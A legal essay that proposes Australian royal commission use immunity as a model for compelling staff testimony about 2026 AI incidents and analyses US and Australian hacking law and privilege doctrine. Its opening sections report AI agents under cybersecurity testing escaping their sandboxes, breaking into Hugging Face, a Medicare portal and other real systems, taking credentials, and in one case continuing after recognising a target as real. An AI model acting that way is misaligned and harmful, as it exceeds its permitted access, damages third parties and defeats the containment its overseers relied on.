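# Use Immunity under Australian Royal Commissions as a Model for Compelled Disclosure of AI Incidents

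## AI incidents and the right not to incriminate oneself

Use immunity is a rule of evidence that bars a court from admitting a person's compelled answers against that person. Australian royal commissions depend on it. A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry that a government appoints to investigate and report on a matter of public importance. It cannot convict anyone or award damages, but it can summon witnesses and demand documents, and a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. A witness before a federal commission must generally answer questions even if the answers are self-incriminating, and in exchange, courts may not admit those answers in a later case against the witness.

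This bargain predates AI and has been used in inquiries into matters such as crime and finance. In mid-2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, which made it a practical question whether the bargain would also draw candid explanations from developers and their staff.

### What the models reached

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Both worked as agents, taking actions on computers instead of only writing text. They ran inside a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the public internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and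 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. The prototype drove most of this activity.

OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported another victim, a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. OpenAI says the agents did all of this to try to solve the test, having inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

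Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access and attacked real companies.

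In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. In another incident, a model published code that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, which involved one company's internet-facing application, the model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta and Google have since made similar disclosures.

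An Australian incident became public in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. According to its timeline, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in the early hours of 19 June. Medicare is the national health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes aggregate figures on health spending. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

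Prime Minister Anthony Albanese placed the breach on 18 July, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). June, the date supported by the tabled documents, is safer because those documents came out later and are closer to the events. The government said the agent had reached no personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other bodies whose websites or systems were involved in the activity: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. According to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute.

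On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, which involved an OpenAI agent. An agent from the same developer had been inside a Medicare system five weeks earlier, and the government had not noticed. Albanese has since said that an inquiry would examine the agencies' failure to detect the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. Neither the taskforce nor the review is a royal commission, so the discussion of commissions and AI staff below is by analogy.

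### What the logs leave out

AI developers keep unusually full records of what their models do. Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions in under two days, which an investigator could reconstruct from logs but not from any witness's memory. Anthropic's transcripts even include the reasoning a model wrote down before it acted. An investigator would need few witnesses to establish what happened on a given server.

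The record contains less about what people knew and why they decided as they did. OpenAI's own chronology suggests where questions would arise. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet from the closed environment, and around that time an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and put fixes in place. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

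Each of these steps involved people whom an investigator would want to question. The internal team could say what it did with its observation in May and whom it told. The on-call staff could say whether they had heard about that observation when they gave their advice in June, and whether they thought they had the authority to stop a run. It also matters a good deal whether the person who approved the restart on 7 July had read what the responders found two days earlier. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Both statements depend on what people knew, and an outsider has little means of checking them except by asking those people.

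Anthropic's account has a similar gap. It attributes the internet access to a "misconfiguration" in one place and, in another, to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments. Logs will show how a machine was configured, but an inquiry into the misunderstanding would need witnesses to explain what one firm's staff told the other's, how the other side understood it, and whether anybody checked. Those witnesses would come from two companies, and each company might prefer that the other be found mistaken. Anthropic says, in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", that it is approaching the fixes as though the responsibility were its own. That is sensible for repairing a system, but an inquiry would still need to find out who believed what.

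Documents can fill part of the gap. The emails and texts tabled in Canberra show, almost hour by hour in places, when each Australian agency learned of the Medicare breach. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the US law firm Ballard Spahr, advises any company that tests with reduced safeguards to record its risk assessment, the containment measures it relied on and the people who approved the decision, as a defence against a claim of recklessness. That record would also give an investigator a list of people to question, but it would contain only the reasons that someone was willing to write down beforehand.

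Jack Nelson, chief information security officer and a lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability would depend on what the companies knew during development, how well they understood what might go wrong, and what guardrails they had in place. These are the facts a safety inquiry most needs, and a prosecutor would need them too.

### Criminal exposure in the United States

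The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It has separate offences for access with intent to defraud and for damaging computers. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the Justice Department's instructions that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

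This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 incidents. According to the public accounts, no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into an outside company. An engineer started a test, and an agent went somewhere the engineer did not expect.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", may offer a way to avoid the problem of proving intent. They suggest that a company might meet that standard by setting a highly capable model to exploit software weaknesses, with its safeguards deliberately off and some path to an outside network. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation.

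Their two precedents do not quite close this gap either. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. But he had written the program to spread to other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent by a carmaker whose remote software update had done unintended damage to a vehicle's system, but the carmaker had meant to send the update. The closest parallel in an AI test would be an engineer who meant the agent to enter the outside system and misjudged only the harm, and nobody has alleged that.

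Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises a more recent decision, from August 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law but that its user might. The decision does not settle what the user must have intended.

Former officials mostly doubt that a prosecution would succeed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to do this, and that it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to its developer. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit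 crimes.

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports on the OpenAI incident would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The companies have already published much of a criminal case, including the acts, the dates and the victims. But Ohm's substitution also adds a guilty human mind, which the reports do not show and the real events may not have involved.

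Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, addressed the missing element by arguing to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth, Kajunju reasoned, everyone in the industry knows what the models can do, and a repetition starts to look "knowing". The argument may not fully persuade a jury, because knowing that agents sometimes escape falls short of knowing that a particular agent will enter a particular company's server. Still, each incident makes the next defendant's position somewhat worse.

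Political pressure also favours prosecution. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had brought criminal charges as of 13 October.

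Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act now that AI agents are testing this assumption. Mills, writing for a small trade site, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". Bailey is not sure that an amendment would help, because such statutes are supposed to be technology-neutral. If passed, the bill would affect people who run future tests, but it could not apply to the events of July 2026, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

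### Criminal exposure in Australia

A prosecutor faces much the same difficulty under Australia's federal Criminal Code. Section 478.1 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intentionally cause access to data behind an access control while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to data and carries up to ten years. The person must know that the change is unauthorised and be at least reckless about whether it will impair the data or someone's access to it.

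Causing the access is easier to prove than the mental elements. Under the Code, a person causes the access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting a test run might qualify. The mental elements are broader than they sound, because a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who thought that an agent might conceivably get out did not intend the access. An engineer who started another run after watching agents get out in run after run is in a worse position, because they would have expected it to happen again.

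In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the scheme, that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model deleted data. On those facts, section 478.1 looks like the closer fit. Even under that section, a defence lawyer could dispute whether an access control protected the information at all, because the model had needed no account or password and the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, conceded that the information was not behind "a particularly high fence".

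A company can commit these offences too. Under the Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. Evidence of that culture comes mostly from employees. An engineer's account of how the team usually treated alerts could therefore matter to a case against the employer, even if the engineer had done nothing criminal.

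### Civil claims

Civil liability is the more likely consequence, and it does not always require proof of intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts think suits against AI companies would most likely rest on negligence. A claimant would have to show that the lab that created, tested or deployed the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and the experts expect foreseeability to become easier to argue as incidents accumulate. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, but the claimant must first establish the violation. Regulators could also act. Some of the people Johnson interviewed thought that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat an agent's unauthorised hack as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and Mills mentions an inquiry by California's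 attorney general.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, would not take legal action for the time being. He also said he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

In a negligence claim, the advice of 27 June that the run could continue would be among the main issues. The defendant would normally be the company, which has more money, rather than the person on call that night. So the employer has its own reasons to care how an employee answers, even when the employee does not fear prison.

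### How much an immunity would be worth

If prosecutors could not convict the engineer anyway, a promise to keep the engineer's answers out of court seems to give the engineer little. Judging by the assessments of Bailey and Raj, this is roughly the case for the incidents of July 2026. The public would then also give up little by making the promise.

Those assessments have a weak point, however. Raj relies on the lack of any indication that the companies directed their agents to enter other networks, but the main public source on that matter is the companies' own reports. Prosecutors lack a person who knew, and a conviction is unlikely partly because staff have not yet been compelled to give answers that might identify one. Only an employee who did know would benefit greatly from the immunity, and that employee's evidence would also be the most useful to a safety inquiry.

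The value of immunity is likely to rise over time. Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, and a wider hacking law would reduce what prosecutors have to prove. An immunity designed now, in Australia or elsewhere, would mostly apply to future incidents, when the risk to a witness may be considerably greater than it was for the staff in mid-2026.

A witness may be entitled to refuse to answer even when conviction is unlikely. The US Supreme Court held in *Hoffman v. United States* (1951) that a witness may refuse a question if the answer could supply one link in a chain of evidence and the witness has reasonable cause to fear danger from answering. Australian courts ask whether there is a real and appreciable risk of prosecution. A cautious lawyer could advise silence under either test, and an inquiry without power to override the refusal would not get the answer.

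### The privilege and the three immunities

The privilege against self-incrimination is a person's right to refuse to give an answer or document that might help to convict them. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer receives an alert about agents it is testing, and an engineer approves restarting the test. The agents then break into a hospital's computers, and an inquiry later asks what the engineer knew. The truthful answer is that a colleague had sent a message the night before, warning that the agents were on the internet and using other people's passwords, and that the engineer let the test go ahead anyway.

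By giving that answer, the engineer admits the knowledge that a prosecutor would otherwise struggle to prove, and reveals that a message exists and that a colleague wrote it. If the privilege applies, the engineer can decline to answer, and the investigators may never learn of the message or its author. The engineer can claim the privilege only against the risk of self-incrimination, not because the answer would incriminate the colleague or embarrass the employer. The employer cannot claim it either, because companies do not have the privilege in Australia or the United States.

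Abrogation is the removal of the privilege by statute. The engineer must then answer or face punishment for refusing, and what the engineer says is compelled testimony. In return, legislatures commonly give the witness one of three levels of protection.

Use immunity covers only the compelled answer itself. At a trial for computer offences, the prosecutor could not read out the transcript in which the engineer admitted knowing. But police who had read it could obtain the message from the company's servers, and the prosecutor could call the colleague as a witness. Both are derived evidence, meaning evidence that investigators found because of the compelled answer, and together they might prove to the jury that the engineer knew.

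Derivative-use immunity bars that evidence as well. The prosecutor could not use the message or the colleague's account if the inquiry's question led the police to them. An exception applies where the prosecutor has an independent source. If police had copied the company's messages under a warrant a week before the engineer gave evidence, the prosecutor could use this message because police did not need the engineer's help to find it. Whether evidence can be used may therefore depend on what investigators held when the witness gave evidence, and on whether they can show it.

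Transactional immunity is a promise not to prosecute a person at all for the matters they testify about. It would protect the engineer even if the police already had the message on the first day. It gives the witness the least to fear but has the greatest downside for the public, because a person whose guilt the police could prove without the testimony would still go free.

| What the prosecutor wants to do | Use immunity | Derivative-use immunity | Transactional immunity |
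|---|---|---|---|
| Read the engineer's answer to the jury | Barred | Barred | No prosecution |
| Use the message, found because of the answer | Allowed | Barred | No prosecution |
| Call the colleague, whom the answer identified | Allowed | Barred | No prosecution |
| Use the message, from a copy that police already held | Allowed | Allowed | No prosecution |

All three kinds of immunity differ from the "liability exemption" for AI labs that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed, according to Tucker. Such an exemption would free a company from responsibility for the harm. Use immunity and derivative-use immunity restrict only the evidence and do not change who is responsible, while transactional immunity shields one witness from prosecution but does not protect the lab. The engineer in the example could still face charges for lying to the inquiry, and the engineer's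 immunity would not stop a prosecutor from using the answer to build a case against the colleague.

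## How an Australian royal commission compels answers and limits their use

Suppose the federal government appointed a royal commission into the hospital break-in, and the commission wanted to question the engineer who approved the restart. Its powers would come from the Royal Commissions Act 1902 (the Act), which Parliament has amended more than thirty times. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (1902) sets out the text in force on 28 March 2026.

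Parliament wrote this law for royal commissions, without AI developers in mind. Weinberg, a Victorian judge, counts some 47 temporary Australian commissions into crime, corruption or impropriety between 1960 and 1991 in *The Impact of Special Commissions of Inquiry* (2014). The three High Court cases that matter most here arose from inquiries into drug trafficking, a dockside union and a failed insurer.

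### Summons, notices and the penalty for refusing

Under section 2, a member of the commission can summon the engineer to a hearing to answer questions on oath, hand over documents, or both. The member can also issue a notice to produce, which requires the engineer to provide documents at a stated time and place, without a hearing. A written-statement notice, which Parliament added in 2018, requires the engineer to give information or a statement in writing. A "document" means any record of information, however stored, so server logs and chat messages qualify.

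These powers suit an AI incident fairly well. Investigators could collect the logs and messages first, then ask everyone on the team for a written chronology. They could limit the hearing to points where the chronologies disagree, such as who had heard about an earlier escape.

If the engineer ignored a summons, the commission's chair could issue a warrant for arrest. Refusing on one day and again at a hearing on another counts as two offences. The Act sets these maximum prison terms:

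| Conduct | Section | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to attend, produce documents or give a written statement | 3 | 2 years |
| Refusing to take the oath or answer a relevant question | 6 | 2 years |
| Giving evidence known to be false or misleading | 6H | 5 years |
| Concealing or destroying documents | 6K | 2 years |
| Harming a person because of their evidence | 6M | 1 year |
| Dismissing an employee because of their evidence | 6N | 1 year |

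A witness with something to hide therefore risks less by refusing once to answer a question than by lying. An employer who punishes a witness for being candid risks even less, and a court could choose to impose only a small fine on the employer.

Section 3 does not apply to a person with a "reasonable excuse", meaning one that would excuse a witness in court. The risk of self-incrimination is such an excuse, so Parliament needed a further provision to remove it in royal commissions.

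### Losing the privilege

The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Privilege against self incrimination* (2019) distinguishes the privilege from the wider right to silence. The right to silence protects a person from having to testify against themselves, whether or not the answers would incriminate them, while the privilege covers only what might incriminate them. A summons overrides the right to silence by requiring the engineer to answer every relevant question, and section 6A overrides the privilege.

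Under section 6A, a natural person cannot refuse to answer a question, produce a document or give a written statement on the ground that it might tend to incriminate them or make them liable to a penalty. The rule therefore also covers sanctions such as civil fines. The section does not mention companies. Weinberg traces their lack of the privilege against self-incrimination to the High Court's decision in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993).

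As an exception, if prosecutors have charged the engineer with an offence and the courts have not finished with the charge, the engineer may refuse to give answers that might incriminate them in that offence. The same applies once someone has started proceedings for a penalty. A police investigation does not trigger the exception, however advanced it is, so an engineer who expects to be charged soon must still answer.

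A government that wants the engineer's explanation therefore has a reason to hold the inquiry before anyone lays charges. If prosecutors go first, they keep the trial clear of compelled testimony, but the inquiry may be unable to question its most important witness until the case ends.

A pending trial can also restrict an inquiry through the law of contempt, which protects trials from outside interference. Roughley (2015), in *Royal Commissions and Contempt of Court*, writes that all five federal royal commissions of the previous decade concerned events that had been, were or might be the subject of court cases. In Roughley's view, the general words of the Act do not authorise conduct that would otherwise be a contempt. A charge against one engineer could therefore also make it harder to question that engineer's colleagues about the same facts, at least in public.

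Legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, still applies in a restricted form. Under section 6AA, a person must claim it within the time the commissioner allows, and the commissioner can inspect the document before ruling on the claim. If the commissioner accepts the claim, the commission must return the document and disregard it. This could matter after an AI incident if the developer had its lawyers run the internal review.

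### Secret processes and model training

An AI developer might also be able to refuse disclosure under section 6D(1), which provides that nothing in the Act obliges a witness to disclose "any secret process of manufacture" to a commission. The Act does not define the phrase. A witness can withhold a secret process even from the commissioners, whereas the commission can protect other sensitive material by sitting in private or forbidding publication.

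Parliament added this exemption in 1912, after a royal commission into the sugar industry had struggled to get evidence from the Colonial Sugar Refining Company. Hansard (1912), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows senators arguing over the wording on 15 August. Senator Chataway, who had worked in a raw sugar mill, thought the exemption was too narrow. He said a mill's chemical records could give it an advantage over its rivals, and he moved to protect "the results or records of technical or chemical control of manufacture" as well. Senator St Ledger supported him, citing a man in the north of England who had discovered by accident how to use manganese in a furnace and could name his own price wherever he worked.

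Senator McGregor, who led for the government, replied that the clause already covered "everything which is of a confidential or secret character in the process of manufacture". He thought adding examples would only narrow it. Chataway doubted that a future commission would care about McGregor's assurance, and predicted the retort "Who is Senator McGregor, any way?" The Senate rejected the amendment.

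A developer would argue that its method of training a model qualifies, because training turns raw materials (data and computing power) into a commercial product by steps that its rivals do not know. The developer may closely guard its choice of data, the order of the training stages and the behaviour it rewards, so secrecy would be easy to show.

"Manufacture" is harder to satisfy, because the word ordinarily refers to making physical goods and a trained model is a large file of numbers. Chataway's speech also counts against the developer. He pointed out that a bill on parliamentary witnesses, then before the other house, protected any "professional or trade secret", and he warned that a witness before a royal commission would have to reveal trade secrets unconnected with manufacture. Parliament therefore used narrower wording than it had available. A modern court might still decide that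 software is manufactured in the relevant sense, but the narrower reading seems stronger.

Even if training methods did qualify, most of the questions that an inquiry would ask about the events of mid-2026 would fall outside the exemption. An on-call engineer can explain why a test continued on 27 June, and the person who approved the restart on 7 July can explain that decision, without revealing how the model was built. The events of 26 May are more difficult because those agents were still in training when they reached the internet. An inquiry might reasonably want to know what the training had rewarded and to see the logs of the training run, which resemble the chemists' records that Chataway wanted to protect. A witness could withhold those logs on McGregor's view of the clause, but on Chataway's view the clause would protect them only with the extra words that the Senate refused to add.

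### What section 6DD keeps out of court

In exchange for the lost privilege, the engineer gets use immunity under section 6DD. Statements or disclosures that a person makes while giving evidence to a commission, or in writing in response to a written-statement notice, are inadmissible against that person. A person's production of a document under compulsion is also inadmissible against them. The immunity applies in civil and criminal proceedings in any federal, state or territory court.

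The protection is automatic, so the engineer does not have to object to each question or identify which answers might be incriminating. It covers harmless answers as well as confessions. The bar applies in civil as well as criminal cases, so neither a prosecutor nor a hospital suing for negligence could use the transcript against the engineer.

The bar in section 6DD protects only the natural person who gave the evidence. It would not stop the hospital from using the engineer's answers in a claim against the employer, although the ordinary hearsay rules might. An engineer who wants to protect an employer or a friend therefore still has a reason to hold back.

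Protection also depends on how the engineer gives information to the commission. Section 6DD does not cover a phone call to the commission's staff explaining what happened, because the call is not evidence given before the commission, or a volunteered email, because it is not a response to a notice. A careful lawyer would probably tell the engineer to wait for a summons or notice before saying anything, which would make it harder for an inquiry to learn quickly from informal conversations.

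Some commissions can hold private sessions, for which the Act gives wider protection. Section 6OE protects what a person says at a private session and what the person tells staff while preparing for one. Parliament created these sessions for the inquiry into institutional child sexual abuse, and the government can extend them to other commissions by regulation. They would be an imperfect fit for an AI incident. A person at a private session is not a witness, and the commission may publish what it learns there about a person only with identifying details removed, unless the person also supplies the information through the formal process. Those conditions would make it hard to inquire into who approved a restart.

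### Documents and their contents

Most of the evidence about an AI incident is likely to be in messages, notes and logs, so section 6DD's exact wording on documents matters. The section makes "the production of a document" inadmissible but does not refer to the document's contents.

Suppose the engineer kept a private notebook during the test and hands it over in response to a notice. Handing it over shows that the notebook exists, that the engineer had it, and that the engineer accepts it is the one the commission asked for. A prosecutor could not use the act of production to prove any of this against the engineer. But that protection does not cover the entry recording the colleague's warning, because the engineer wrote it before the commission asked for anything.

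Another part of the Act suggests that a court could admit the entry. In March 2026 Parliament added protections for people who give intelligence or operationally sensitive information to certain commissions in breach of secrecy laws. In a case about such a breach, section 6PD makes both the document and "the giving, making or production" of it inadmissible. Parliament would have had little reason to name the document separately if barring its production also barred its contents.

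The better view is that the notebook's contents stay admissible if the prosecutor can prove them other than by its production to the commission. A colleague might recognise the handwriting, for example, or police might seize the notebook under a warrant after the commission had returned it. A defence lawyer could argue that handing over the notebook is a "disclosure" in the course of giving evidence, and that section 6DD therefore protects everything in it, but that reading would make the separate rule about production almost redundant.

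If the engineer prepares a written statement in answer to a notice, section 6DD protects the statement itself. The engineer's explanation to the commission would therefore stay out of court, but the messages and notes from the night of the test probably would not.

### From the 1912 amendment to *Sorby*

The idea behind section 6DD came from England. In 2007 the High Court of Australia, in *X v Australian Prudential Regulation Authority*, traced it to the trial of a magistrate named Merceron, accused of corruptly licensing public houses he owned. A House of Commons committee had already compelled him to answer its questions, and the trial judge let the prosecution use his answers. Later in the nineteenth century, British statutes that set up particular commissions barred prosecutors from using such answers. The High Court thought the British Parliament may have been responding to the Merceron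 ruling.

Australia's original Act of 1902 had eight sections, none of which barred the use of a witness's answers against them. The *Royal Commissions Act 1912* added the first version of section 6DD, which made a witness's answers to a commission's questions inadmissible against the witness in Australian courts, except in proceedings for an offence against the Act. The section did not mention documents.

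The bill was contentious, mainly because it raised the fine for refusing to answer from £50 to £500. According to Hansard (1912) for 14 August, St Ledger compared the reasoning behind the penalties to that of the Inquisition and the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for arbitrary punishment. The next day, Senator Givens asked whether the big combines or Parliament were to be supreme in the country. Hansard also records a long argument about whether a commission should have to offer witnesses their travel expenses before it could have them arrested. The senators agreed to section 6DD without debate, and none of them explained why the bar covered only a witness's answers.

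The sugar company challenged the commission's powers in court the same year. In October 1912 the High Court held that the Act was valid, but its four judges divided evenly on whether a commission could compel evidence on subjects outside federal power. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, later ruled for the company. An inquiry into AI developers would probably stay within federal limits, because the Constitution gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications and over foreign and trading corporations.

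The 1912 amendment barred the use of a witness's answers but did not expressly require the witness to give incriminating ones. For seventy years, it was unclear whether the bar removed the privilege against self-incrimination by implication. Darryl Sorby and Hans Czajkowski tested the point in 1982, when they refused to answer questions in Brisbane before the Stewart Royal Commission into drug trafficking. *Commission challenged*, a newspaper report from that November preserved by Papers Past, warned that a government defeat would severely limit the ability of this and future commissions to gather information.

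Before the High Court ruled, Parliament expressly abrogated the privilege against self-incrimination by inserting section 6A. The amendment received assent on 24 December 1982 and took effect on 1 February 1983. In *Sorby v Commonwealth* (1983), the High Court held that section 6DD alone had not removed the privilege. That section's bar on use was narrower than the privilege, because it allowed derived evidence to be used and left the witness in real danger of conviction.

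The court also rejected the argument that the Constitution guarantees the privilege, which left Parliament free to remove it in clear words. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Protections from statutory encroachment* lists countries where a constitution or human rights statute protects the privilege, including the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory protect it in their human rights statutes, but the Constitution does not prevent the federal Parliament from removing it.

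Parliament has not closed the gap in protection for derived evidence that *Sorby* identified. The Federal Register of Legislation shows that Parliament replaced sections 6A and 6DD in 2001 and amended both in 2006 and 2018, but none of those changes added derivative-use immunity. Parliament had once included such immunity in the statute for the National Crime Authority, a former investigative body, so its omission from the Act looks deliberate.

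### False evidence and *Giannarelli*

Under section 6H, it is an offence to intentionally give a commission evidence, at a hearing or in a written statement, that one knows to be false or misleading on a matter material to the inquiry. An engineer who honestly misremembers the time of an alert commits no offence. An engineer who describes the alert accurately but deliberately implies that nobody else had seen it might commit one, because the evidence could be misleading even if each detail is true.

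To prove that a witness lied, a prosecutor has to show the court what the witness said. Section 6DD(2) allows this by lifting the bar on using the testimony in proceedings "for an offence against this Act". The High Court read those words strictly in *Giannarelli v The Queen* (1983). Victorian prosecutors had charged the defendants with perjury over their evidence to the Costigan Royal Commission, which investigated a union of ship painters and dockers. Because the charges were under state criminal law and not the Act, the High Court held that section 6DD made the testimony inadmissible and quashed the convictions. A court in Papua New Guinea applied the decision to a perjury charge over testimony to an inquiry, in an appeal reported by PacLII, a database of Pacific court decisions.

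*Giannarelli* is mostly reassuring for the engineer. The court enforced the bar even for people whom a jury had found to be liars, so an honest witness can expect a court to enforce it too. The result also left prosecutors clearly able to charge witnesses under section 6H in future cases.

### Reprisals, regulators and *X v APRA*

The engineer may fear prosecution less than damage to their career, since an employee who describes a company's failures in public could lose their job or struggle to find another. Section 6M makes it an offence to cause any person loss or disadvantage "for or on account of" their evidence, and section 6N specifically covers an employer who dismisses or prejudices an employee for that reason.

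Both offences date from 1912, but the burden on employers has since become lighter. An employer originally had to prove that it had dismissed the worker for some other reason. Under the present Act, it only has to point to evidence of another reason, and the prosecution must then disprove that reason. This may be difficult if the engineer's own testimony describes a serious mistake.

In *X v APRA*, the High Court considered what "for or on account of" means. The case followed the 2001 collapse of HIH, a large insurance group. Two senior managers of a German reinsurer, whom the court called X and Y, worked outside Australia but travelled there to give statements and oral evidence to the royal commission. In February 2005 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises insurers, wrote to both with its preliminary view that they were not fit and proper people to hold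 senior insurance roles in Australia. APRA relied in detail on their own evidence to the commission in these letters.

X and Y argued that disqualification would be an unlawful reprisal under section 6M. Their lawyers said that even an initial decision would hurt them once public, partly because they would have to report it to regulators in other countries. A lower court had answered that any harm would come from the facts the managers had admitted, not from giving evidence about them. The High Court called that distinction illusory, reasoning that punishing a witness for the content of an answer is no different from punishing the witness for answering.

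The managers lost anyway. The court held that section 6M applies only when someone acts with something like a purpose or motive of harming a person because they testified. APRA was carrying out its ordinary statutory duties, and the Act allows a commission to pass evidence to regulators. The managers' testimony could therefore provide "some, or even all" of the material for a decision to disqualify them.

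Section 6DD did not help X and Y either. They had abandoned their argument under it in the trial court, where Justice Lindgren said that the section "neither prohibits nor compels, but merely makes certain things inadmissible in evidence". The High Court agreed that a rule about evidence in court did not apply to a regulator's own deliberations. Justice Kirby, who wrote separately, reached the same result but thought section 6DD was relevant context for interpreting section 6M.

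*X v APRA* is probably more relevant to AI staff than its subject suggests, because the witnesses were foreign employees who came to Australia and explained their company's conduct. If a future law required AI developers to appoint approved safety managers, a regulator could use a manager's compelled testimony to remove that manager from the role, even though the immunity would keep the testimony out of a negligence trial.

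The case is less helpful to an employer that dismisses a witness, because a company has no statutory duty like APRA's and a court would have to examine its motive more closely. A company that already knew from its own logs who had approved the restart would have a fairly good argument that it dismissed the engineer for the mistake, not for testifying about it. This would be harder to show if the company learned who approved the restart only from the engineer's testimony and dismissed the engineer a week later.

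### Referral to police

APRA could rely on the managers' evidence partly because of section 6P. If a commission obtains information that relates, or may relate, to a breach of any Australian law, it may pass that information to an attorney-general, the federal director of public prosecutions, the police or the authority that enforces that law. The section covers breaches that carry civil or administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. Separate provisions allow a commission to refer information to other royal commissions, the Australian Crime Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commissioner.

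The commission decides whether referral is appropriate, and it could keep the engineer's evidence to itself. It could also restrict publication under section 6D(3) so that police could not read the transcript online. The HIH commission, by contrast, put a complete transcript of its hearings on its website.

Once police have the evidence, section 6P(2C) lets them use it to perform their functions, subject to section 6DD. Section 6DD controls only what a court may admit, so police can use the engineer's answer to find the colleague's message. Nothing in the Act makes that message inadmissible, though a judge may have some general power to exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair.

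The rules on old records support the same conclusion. When a commission no longer needs its records, the government can make regulations giving custody of them to another body, such as the federal police or the director of public prosecutions. Under section 9, the custodian may then use the records for "law enforcement purposes", which include investigating possible offences and preparing prosecutions. It does not have to notify the witness or obtain consent. Section 9(12) preserves the bar in section 6DD, so Parliament evidently expected investigators to work from testimony they could not put before a court.

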